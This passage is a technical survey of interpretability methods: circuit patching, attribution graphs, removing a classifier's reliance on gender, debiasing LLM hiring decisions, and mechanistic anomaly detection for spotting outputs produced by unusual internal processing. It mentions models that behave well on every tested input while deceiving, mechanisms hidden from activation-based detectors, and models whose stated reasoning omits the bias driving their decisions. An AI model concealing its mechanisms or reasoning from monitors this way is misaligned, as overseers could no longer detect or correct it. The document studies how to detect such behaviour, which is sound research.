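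Gradient estimates are sometimes not good enough to use. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models balance parentheses, tried a gradient method for connections but got no reasonably faithful circuits, so it went back to full patching. A sensible compromise is to use gradients to make a shortlist, then patch everything on it and anything the specification forbids, however low its estimated rank.

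### Maps of many effects

A circuit is a set of components and connections that accounts for some behaviour. Marks and colleagues build circuits from sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to interpret than attention heads or neurons. In symbols, the autoencoder writes an activation x as

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is its strength, b is a constant, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The researchers treat every fᵢ and every ε as a component of the network. They estimate each one's indirect effect with integrated gradients, discard those below a threshold, then do the same for the connections.

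Marks and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70M, using the task of predicting "do" or "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". In the resulting circuit, some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural. Others detect the end of the clause about the managers and carry that information there, and a last group makes the matching verb more likely. They also used such circuits on the classifier that relied on gender.

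To test a circuit C, they mean-ablate everything outside it and calculate

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's full performance on the metric. For completeness, they score everything outside the circuit in the same way, and the result should be close to 0. This second test catches backups. If a classifier computes max(g, p), a circuit that contains only p scores 1 on female nurses when the baseline is zero. The part left out, g, also scores 1, so the circuit is incomplete.

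In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the performance on the verb tasks, while explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500. This comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are, because each error term combines many uninterpreted numbers. Removing the error terms from the network's main stream of activations severely damaged performance. The researchers also excluded the earliest layers from the test because components there respond to specific words. The circuit for the athlete sentence, which they kept small enough to label by hand, had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

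An attribution graph maps the computation behind one output on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced the version Anthropic uses in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace the network's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of neurons between its attention layers, with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLPs' output instead of rebuilding their input. Each of its features can contribute to the output of every later MLP.

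The researchers then hold the attention patterns fixed at the values they took on the prompt and add error nodes to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The replacement now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and its features affect one another linearly. The connection from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

where aₛ is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the strength of the direct link. This is how much the input to t would fall if someone set s to zero and kept every other feature fixed.

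When an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", a graph of its internal paths showed separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each promoting that word's initial. A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. According to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended this work.

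### Tests against known answers

Researchers can check whether such tools work by planting a dependence in a model and seeing if the tools find it. Early tests of this kind used saliency maps, which score input pixels by their contribution to the output. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, found that the methods it tested could reveal reliance on a spurious background. But the study's participants failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

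The results were worse when users did not know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models that verifiably relied on planted cues. They tested saliency maps, scores for human concepts, and rankings of the training examples behind an answer. These methods all failed to detect unknown cues reliably, especially cues that are hard to see, such as a slightly blurred background. Saliency maps also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a cue it did not use. The Flickr tag was an easier case, because anyone who looked at the corner of the heatmap could read it.

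*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown spurious cues. It compares explanations from models that rely on a spurious cue with explanations from models that don't. An investigator with only one suspect model can't make this comparison.

#### Patches that succeed for the wrong reason

Patching tests causes directly, but it can put the network into a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. A patch that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) produces (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance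 of √2r from the centre. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference. It is a problem if the unusual activation triggers a hidden pathway that gives the expected answer but that the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) had already demonstrated this kind of illusion for patches along chosen directions.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured the problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt and could activate only when an intervention produced unusual activity. For any successful patch, Liu and Chen could switch off the pathways and check whether the answer changed.

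Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that swapping the activation along it between two inputs swaps the answers. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", 81–100% of DAS's successes got more than half of their effect from the planted pathways when those pathways were visible as unusual activity in single units. DAS can therefore find a gender direction that works when patched, even though the model doesn't normally use it. Several common measures of how unnatural the patched activation looked were worse than chance at detecting these false successes on this task.

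Liu and Chen had more success with a test further along the network. They kept every later neuron within its range on normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. This separated false successes from real ones well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00, when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When only the combination of values was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

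When no pathways were planted, the problem was rare in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, using a version of DAS that had to avoid the directions most likely to matter. Nobody knows the true mechanism in the unmodified model, so these are only suspected errors.

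#### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

The faithfulness score can also be misleading. When an investigator ablates everything outside a circuit, the components inside it receive abnormal inputs, and the circuit may score well because it works on those inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that four automatic methods had found in language models. In 13.2–24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts.

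The choice of baseline, meaning the activations used as replacements, made a large difference. The researchers tested the score on circuits they had edited themselves, using a task in which the model had to complete a year with a later one. The score picked the worse of two edited circuits in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. With zeros, the circuit it picked was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate than the other. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors that the researchers selected, which supports their explanation. However, their measure of behaviour also replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, so it is not neutral between the two baselines.

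*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a stronger guarantee, a proof that a circuit stays faithful for every replacement value in a continuous range. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well in a competition on finding circuits, as did filtering out components with unstable effects.

#### How far to trust an attribution graph

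An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues use it to generate hypotheses to test on the original model. They ablated features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted well which effects would be large. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers.

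Some gaps in these graphs can hide improper reliance. Because the method holds attention fixed, a graph shows what information moved between words but not why the model attended to it. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the "B" option, but not how the model knew that 1945 was correct. If the model had chosen "B" because the user hinted at it, the graph might not have shown that either. When the researchers gave the model a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

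A graph may also leave out steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a small logical network whose circuit is known in advance. In that network, the transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that give the same results. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case in a larger model, where a mutually reinforcing chain of "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features did not appear in the cross-layer graph. If a specification allows gender to affect the answer only through qualifications, it is hard to check with a graph that may omit the intermediate step.

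### Choosing the unit, the baseline and the metric

Every measurement of this kind involves a choice of what to change, what to put in its place and how to score the result.

| Choice | What speaks for it | How failure shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Unit:** attention head or layer | Few enough to patch directly | Ablation disturbs unrelated behaviour |
| **Unit:** neuron | No reconstruction error | Circuits are large and hard to label |
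| **Unit:** sparse autoencoder feature | Easier to interpret, smaller circuits | Error terms carry much of the effect |
| **Unit:** direction trained with DAS | Aims at one chosen property | The effect vanishes when later neurons stay in their normal range |
| **Baseline:** zero | Needs no second input | Rankings change under another baseline |
| **Baseline:** mean | Less arbitrary than zero | The average may match no real input |
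| **Baseline:** another input | Changes one property and holds others fixed | Results vary with the input chosen |
| **Metric:** difference between two answers' scores | Shows partial effects | Rises when a patch merely damages the wrong answer |
| **Metric:** probability | Easy to understand | Jumps near the middle and hardly moves near 0 or 1 |
| **Metric:** accuracy | Often what matters in the end | Stays flat until an answer flips |
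| **Metric:** KL divergence | Compares the whole output | Reacts to changes that don't matter |

Sparse autoencoder features are not always the best unit of analysis. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested how well different methods locate a known variable inside a model. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons. But DAS needs someone to name the variable first, so it suits a forbidden feature already in the specification.

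Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend using another input as the baseline. The choice of the two inputs determines what the test can find. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people, but not those that detect a political leader or predict that a country's name comes next, since these do the same thing on both prompts. Similarly, patching between prompts about two female nurses can't show an effect of gender.

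Changing the baseline can also reveal a dependence. With equal numbers of female nurses and male professors in the data, g averages 0.5. In the max(g, p) classifier, zero ablation of g changes neither group's score, but mean ablation raises the male professors' score from 0 to 0.5.

Heimersheim and Nanda most trust the difference between two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. With only two answers, raising the logit difference from −1 to 1 raises the first answer's probability from 27% to 73%. Raising it from −7 to −5 is an equally large change inside the network, but it raises the probability only from 0.1% to 0.7%. An investigator who looked at probabilities could easily overlook a forbidden path on examples where one answer already has nearly all the probability.

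The logit difference can also mislead. After a corrupted input, the model usually gives the wrong answer a high logit, so a patch that simply breaks the model lowers that logit and looks like an improvement. Checking each answer's logit separately shows whether the right answer's logit rose.

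## A worked case: a profession classifier that relied on gender

Marks and colleagues experimented with a classifier that sorted nurses from professors by gender. They found and removed this shortcut without using any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, through a procedure they call Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT).

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a public dataset that records each person's profession and gender. The researchers drew two sets from it. The ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. SHIFT used the balanced set only for scoring.

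1. **Train the classifier.** The researchers ran the ambiguous biographies through Pythia-70M, averaged the activations of its second-to-last layer over all the words, and fitted a linear classifier, or head, to those averages. The language model itself stayed frozen.
2. **Rank the features.** With integrated gradients, they estimated how much switching off each sparse autoencoder feature would hurt the head on the ambiguous data. A threshold left 67 features.
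3. **Read them.** For each feature, they looked at the passages that activated it most and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
4. **Switch them off.** They set those 55 features to zero.
5. **Retrain the head.** They fitted the head again on the same ambiguous data, with the 55 features still off.

Most of the features were easy to interpret. One responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so Marks and colleagues ablated it. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of the most influential features at 81.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. Marks and colleagues also tried SHIFT with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

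| Classifier, scored on balanced data | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, head retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

In the gender column, "nurse" counts as a guess that the person is a woman, so a classifier that ignores gender scores about 50%. The last column gives the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

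A little algebra shows what changed. Let a be the accuracy on the half of the balanced data where gender and profession point to the same answer, and let d be the share of the other half on which the classifier follows profession. Then:

- profession accuracy = (a + d) / 2
- gender accuracy = (a + 1 − d) / 2

The original classifier was 99% accurate on the kind of biography it had trained on, but only 25% accurate on male nurses and female professors. Switching off the features raised the second figure to 85% but lowered the first to 93%. Retraining brought accuracy to 91% on the kind of biography in the original training data and 95% on male nurses and female professors. The retrained classifier matches the one trained on balanced data in overall accuracy, though its accuracy on its worst group is still about three points lower.

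The researchers also used the balanced data to choose which features to ablate, taking the 55 that contributed most to gender accuracy. Overall profession accuracy was again 88.5%, but accuracy for the worst group was only 62.9%, compared with 76.0% when people chose the features without the balanced data's labels. Ablating 55 neurons chosen in a similar way gave an overall profession accuracy of 75.5%.

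Concept bottleneck probing, a much simpler method, did fairly well. The researchers listed 20 words that ought to matter, such as "triage" and "tenure", and described each biography only by how similar its activations were to the model's activations for those words. A head trained on the 20 similarities reached 83.3% accuracy, with 67.7% for the worst group. The method requires someone to list in advance everything the answer is allowed to depend on, which is feasible for two professions but hard for tasks where nobody knows all the legitimate factors.

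### Whether the labels came from easier data

The researchers interpreted the features using passages from The Pile, a large collection of general text also used to train the sparse autoencoders. A reader of Marks's account objected that if the feature labels depended on passages about male nurses and female professors in The Pile, SHIFT had solved something closer to the relaxed version of the problem.

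Marks strongly expected the features to be about as easy to interpret from the ambiguous biographies alone, and saw no fundamental reason why even subtler behaviours would require text on which the two rules give different answers.

This answer is convincing about labelling, but it is less clear that it covers the training of the autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder does better if it can use one feature where it would otherwise need two, so training one only on female nurses and male professors would somewhat favor merging "woman" with "nurse". The merging would probably be incomplete, because the autoencoder processes one word at a time and "she" and "RN" are different words. Training and labelling a new set of features on ambiguous biographies alone would settle whether this is a problem.

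The people who judged the features had also built the dataset around gender, so they knew what kind of shortcut to expect. SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how well someone without it would do.

### A small model and an obvious attribute

Later work suggests that this shortcut relied largely on individual words. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, using autoencoders at different places in Pythia-70M. Ablating gender features throughout the model raised profession accuracy from 59% to 88%. Ablating them only in the embedding, the first step, where the model looks up each word separately, raised it to 86%. Blanking out "she", "he" and first names in the text might therefore have worked nearly as well. The experiment provides little evidence about shortcuts that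 a model computes from many words together and that no single word reveals.

The team got 90% with a single TopK autoencoder, a newer type that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features active. So the method doesn't need autoencoders throughout the model.

The gender shortcut was weaker in a larger model. Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier head on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model some 30 times larger, and the head relied mainly on profession. On balanced data, it scored 86% for profession and 64% for gender. With large training batches, gender accuracy fell below 55%, which left almost no shortcut to remove. The researchers therefore reversed the task and ablated profession features to improve gender accuracy, which rose to 83%. Two heads trained on the same ambiguous data can learn different rules because of the underlying model or even the batch size.

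SHIFT's original setting was also easy because training changed only the linear head. Nobody had trained the language model to use gender, let alone to hide that it did.

### From experiment to benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. It scores the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

S = (accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy when trained on the right labels − original accuracy)

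The original experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 before retraining. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of a human reader. It read five passages for each feature and rated how closely the feature related to gender or profession. Its ratings agreed moderately with the researchers' labels, scoring 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

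*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses the more common version, which selects features with a probe trained on gender labels instead of relying on a reader, then ablates a fixed number of them, usually 20. It covers four pairs of professions, such as surgeon and psychologist, and four pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, where the shortcut is whether the review is positive. *SAEBench* applied this and seven other tests to more than 200 autoencoders, and *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same task to evaluate combinations of autoencoders.

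This makes the test fast and repeatable, but it also changes what the test measures. A high score means that an autoencoder represents gender in a few features that can be removed without much harm to the classification of profession. It no longer shows that an investigator who had never thought of gender would have found the classifier's reliance on it.

On the benchmark, most types of autoencoder scored lower as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, and ablating more features did not generally fix this. The researchers suspect that larger autoencoders split a concept into many narrow features, so an investigator who removes the obvious ones leaves others behind. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size on Gemma-2-2B, but their advantage did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M.

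### Removing gender directly

An investigator who already suspects that a classifier relies on gender can remove gender without finding individual features. One method, LEACE, edits the activations so that their average is the same for men and women, after which no linear classifier can recover gender from them. But this would fail on the ambiguous biographies, where every man is a professor and every woman is a nurse. Equalising the averages for men and women would also equalise them for the two professions, so a linear head could predict neither. Direct removal therefore needs gender labels from data in which gender doesn't determine profession, such as data that includes male nurses and female professors. SHIFT doesn't need these labels because a person can see that "née" relates to gender and "RN" to profession.

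Even with such labels, linear removal may change decisions only slightly. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) applied LEACE to all 28 professions in Bias in Bios. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 81.1%, and the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession shrank from 14.2 points to 12.1. With the last layer retrained, the gap was 13.1 points. Two other removal methods gave similar results.

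Linear methods may leave gender information that a more complex classifier can recover. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) presents an edit meant to prevent this. After the edit, three kinds of nonlinear probe recovered gender from the biographies with 54.3–56.8% accuracy, compared with 53.7% from always guessing the more common gender. Profession accuracy on the same activations was 73–75%.

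Sparse autoencoders can also be the weaker tool when the investigator knows what to look for. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) trained classifiers for various known properties and tested them on eight datasets of altered text, such as text in another language. Logistic regression on the activations often performed better than a classifier based on an autoencoder feature. The comparison did not test SHIFT's main attraction, which is that the investigator doesn't have to name the shortcut first.

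*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the search more automatic and reduces the computation it needs. The method uses regression to find which earlier features predict later ones and the final answer, with a penalty that sets weak links to zero. It takes one forward pass per input and no gradients. The experiments include models of up to 9 billion parameters, and on the biographies the method performed about as well as SHIFT with much less computation. However, it only observes the network, and Yin and colleagues say that they aim to map dependencies rather than measure individual causal effects. This is a weakness on ambiguous data, where gender and nursing features rise and fall together whichever one the classifier uses, so an investigator would still want to ablate the features the method picks out.

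*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole sequence for text classifiers. The method proposes shortcuts, checks that they affect the answer, and reduces the classifier's reliance on them. On a dataset of online comments, the repaired classifier's accuracy for the worst group was 70.1%, matching a standard method that requires people to label the groups by hand. The repair retrains the last layer on balanced groups, so it needs examples where the shortcut and the right answer disagree, and the ambiguous biographies contain none.

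### Race and gender in simulated hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied full language models rather than a tiny classifier. They asked the models whether to interview candidates for information technology jobs. Each real résumé appeared in versions that differed only in the name and pronouns, which signalled a Black or white, male or female candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between versions.

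The study covered commercial models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the main results average over the four. In a bare setting, these instructions seemed to work, with gaps of about 2 percentage points or less in the open models. When the researchers kept the instructions but added realistic details, such as the employer's name, the location and a description of company culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 points to 11.

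Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but removing it made little difference. Other audits have had partly similar results. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), nearly all of the 22 models in an evaluation covering 70 professions favoured women, but the direction of the bias may depend on how the task and the job description are worded.

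Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the prompt included Meta's description and asked for a plain yes-or-no answer, the three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed the gap, and telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Someone who tested only the version with reasoning might have concluded that the bias was gone.

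Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning, despite the bias in their decisions. Karvonen and Marks also found none in Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations for 63 résumés on which its decision changed when the candidate's demographic details changed. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams", whose military experience it considered transferable, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had an identical résumé, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company. However, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searches automatically for biases that models leave out of their reasoning, found some models whose hiring decisions depended on race or gender but whose reasoning mentioned it.

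To remove the bias in the open models, Karvonen and Marks took a gender direction and a race direction from a separate set of artificial scenarios. Each direction, u, is the difference between the average activations for two groups, rescaled to length 1. They then replaced every activation v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups along u. Every candidate therefore has the same, neutral value in that direction. The researchers made this change at every word and in every layer. They had first tried setting the value to zero, but this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

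The edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni group, although the directions came from scenarios that stated race or signalled it through a person's name. Deleting names from résumés would not have removed that clue.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In the realistic setting, it also raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but this 13.5-point rise looks too large for that. Closing even a 12-point gap by accepting more of the less favoured half of the candidates would raise the overall rate by only 6 points. The edit probably made this model more lenient in general, which an employer would need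 to know.

The researchers used internal evidence differently here than in SHIFT. They chose race and gender in advance and found the bias through input-output testing, by comparing answers to paired résumés. They then looked inside the models to fix it.

Karvonen and Marks made one attempt at detection, which they describe as exploratory. They used attribution patching to find the sparse autoencoder features that most affected the choice between "yes" and "no", then tested whether these features could predict which apparently unbiased models would become biased in realistic settings. Models with more race and gender features among these tended to show more bias later. But the researchers had few models and many ways to run the analysis, so the pattern could easily have been due to chance. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

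## Flagging outputs produced by unusual internal processing

SHIFT and the hiring study both needed people who could name the improper feature or recognise it on sight. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for cases in which nobody can do either. The investigator describes the internal processing behind the model's outputs on a trusted set of examples, where the model behaves normally. The investigator then flags any later output that this processing does not explain.

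A model may handle a strange input in its usual way, or an ordinary-looking input in a strange way. The Alignment Research Center therefore defines anomalies by how the model processes an input, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs. Let f(x) be a number calculated from the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that a diamond will appear on camera, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on the trusted set, and how much comes from something new.

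### Christiano's proposal and heuristic arguments

Paul Christiano, who helped formulate the ELK problem, set out this approach for the Alignment Research Center in 2022. Suppose the diamond in every trusted example looks the same from one video frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then replaces it with a convincing fake between two frames. The model predicts the same picture, but the old explanation no longer applies because the arrangement of atoms did not stay in place. Christiano suspects that a robber cannot steal the diamond and still have it appear on camera for the normal reason.

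This requires a definition of "explanation". Nobody expects to prove that the weights of a large network produce a given pattern, so the Center is looking for something weaker than a proof, which it calls a heuristic argument. This is a way to estimate a quantity by working through a computation and assuming that its parts are independent unless someone points out a connection, which can change the estimate.

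The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this with number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if the whole number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we want the average of λ over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). We work out λ for 1,000 of them, and the values add up to 40. If we estimate by sampling, we assume that the other numbers resemble the ones we checked, so the estimate is 40/1,000 = 0.04. If we use a heuristic argument, we presume that +1 and −1 are equally likely and that one value provides no information about another. The unchecked values are then expected to add up to 0, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

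The Center wants to avoid extrapolating from checked cases because a deceptive model might behave well on every input anyone has tried. The Center expects that if the presumption of independence is wrong, some structure explains why and can be added to the argument.

Christiano's procedure allows for the fact that a real explanation would combine many mechanisms and that a few bad cases might have slipped into the trusted set. The investigator picks a number ε that is larger than the share of trusted cases with a bad cause. A subset of the mechanisms counts as "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted set. The investigator then measures how much of a new output each plausibly good subset explains, and uses the lowest amount.

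For example, suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted set for three reasons: nobody tried to steal it (90% of cases), a guard stopped the thief (9.5%), or someone faked the footage unnoticed (0.5%). Let ε be 1%. The first two reasons account for 99.5% of cases, so they form a plausibly good subset. They don't explain a new case of faked footage, so the procedure flags it. Without the guard, the other two reasons account for only 90.5% of cases, so every plausibly good subset includes the guard, and the procedure doesn't flag a new case where a guard stops a thief. If guards had stopped thieves in only 0.4% of trusted cases, the procedure would flag that new case too.

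Nobody has made this kind of flagging work on a real network. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the Alignment Research Center has mostly set anomaly detection aside while it tries to explain why models perform well. The weights alone may not be enough for such an explanation. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm could extract more from the code than its input-output behaviour. The Center therefore plans to watch a network during training and record structure as it forms.

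Christiano returned to lead the Center in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is practical.

### Distance in activation space

Detectors that exist today replace the explanation with a statistical summary. The simplest summary is the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations on the trusted set. The anomaly score of a new activation x is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

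d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Dividing by the covariance makes the score sensitive to unusual combinations of values. Suppose two units each have mean 0 and variance 1 on the trusted set, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because the units have opposite signs at that point, which is rare in the trusted set.

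*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested this on models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make a systematic error when it mentions Bob. In one arithmetic task, the error is adding one to the first digit of the correct sum. The trusted set contained Alice's easiest questions. The researchers ran a probe on every layer, combined the probes' outputs into one list per question and calculated the list's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted set. They used this distance to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, with an average AUROC of about 0.94 for supervised probes.

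This may overstate how well the detector identified faulty reasoning. Every trusted prompt contained the name "Alice" and no anomalous prompt did, so a detector could succeed by checking for the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and test prompts used twelve other names of each kind. In a comparison on one model, detection was worse or no better with the larger set of names on every dataset except modular addition.

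Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many detectors on each. The table shows results for five tasks where both models learned to treat the two kinds of name differently.

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
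| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection was nearly perfect in arithmetic, but on city populations it was good on Mistral and little better than guessing on Llama. The population data had an accidental flaw, since the right answers were overwhelmingly "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. That may have hurt the detectors, but they still worked on Mistral. An investigator with a new model and task could not have known which result to expect.

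Detection was about as good on questions where the Alice rule and the Bob rule agree as on questions where they disagree. This is directly relevant to models that give the same answers for different reasons. With Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC on Mistral was 0.83 where the rules agreed and 0.79 where they disagreed, and on Llama it was 0.75 and 0.71. However, the models had learned during fine-tuning which names go with which rule, so the detectors may have picked up the type of name rather than the faulty calculation.

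Johnston and colleagues also built detectors that use attribution patching to estimate how much ablating each attention head would change the answer. These estimates match the idea of unusual processing more closely than activations do, because they measure what affects the output. On average, the attribution detectors did about as well as activation detectors on Mistral, with a best score of 0.85 for each, and slightly worse on Llama (0.73 compared with 0.76).

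Activation detectors and attribution detectors failed in partly different cases. Across datasets and layers, scores from two activation detectors had a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.60 for an activation detector and an attribution detector. In several cases where activation detectors did no better than chance, attribution detectors did modestly better. However, simply joining the two sets of measurements did not improve detection.

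Those scores are for detectors that had only the trusted set. When the researchers also supplied the unlabelled test data, the best average rose to 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. They compare this easier setting to a low-stakes deployment in which a developer can collect odd cases and gradually improve the detector. In a high-stakes deployment, the detector might have to catch the first bad case.

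*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much worse detectors perform without examples of the problem. For six language models, it fits detectors to safe prompts and tests them on unsafe ones. Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.76 and 0.91. Two new detectors, which compare each prompt with similar safe prompts using a small set of sparse autoencoder features, scored between 0.76 and 0.94. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples scored at least 0.97 on every model. These detectors look for unsafe requests, which can be unusual inputs even if the model processes them in a familiar way.

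Any method based on activations has a further limitation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that current tools for finding features identify which features are active but not which mechanisms are, because the network's parameters implement the mechanisms. Two mechanisms could produce similar activations, and someone who wanted to hide a mechanism could train a model to make the activations similar.

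### Correlating losses under small changes to the weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations and work with the weights. They change the weights slightly at random and observe which outputs suffer together. If a model recognises two photographs of aeroplanes by their wings, a change that damages its wing detector should make it less sure of both answers. If it calls a third picture an aeroplane because of a hidden checkerboard pattern, the same change should matter much less. The procedure is as follows:

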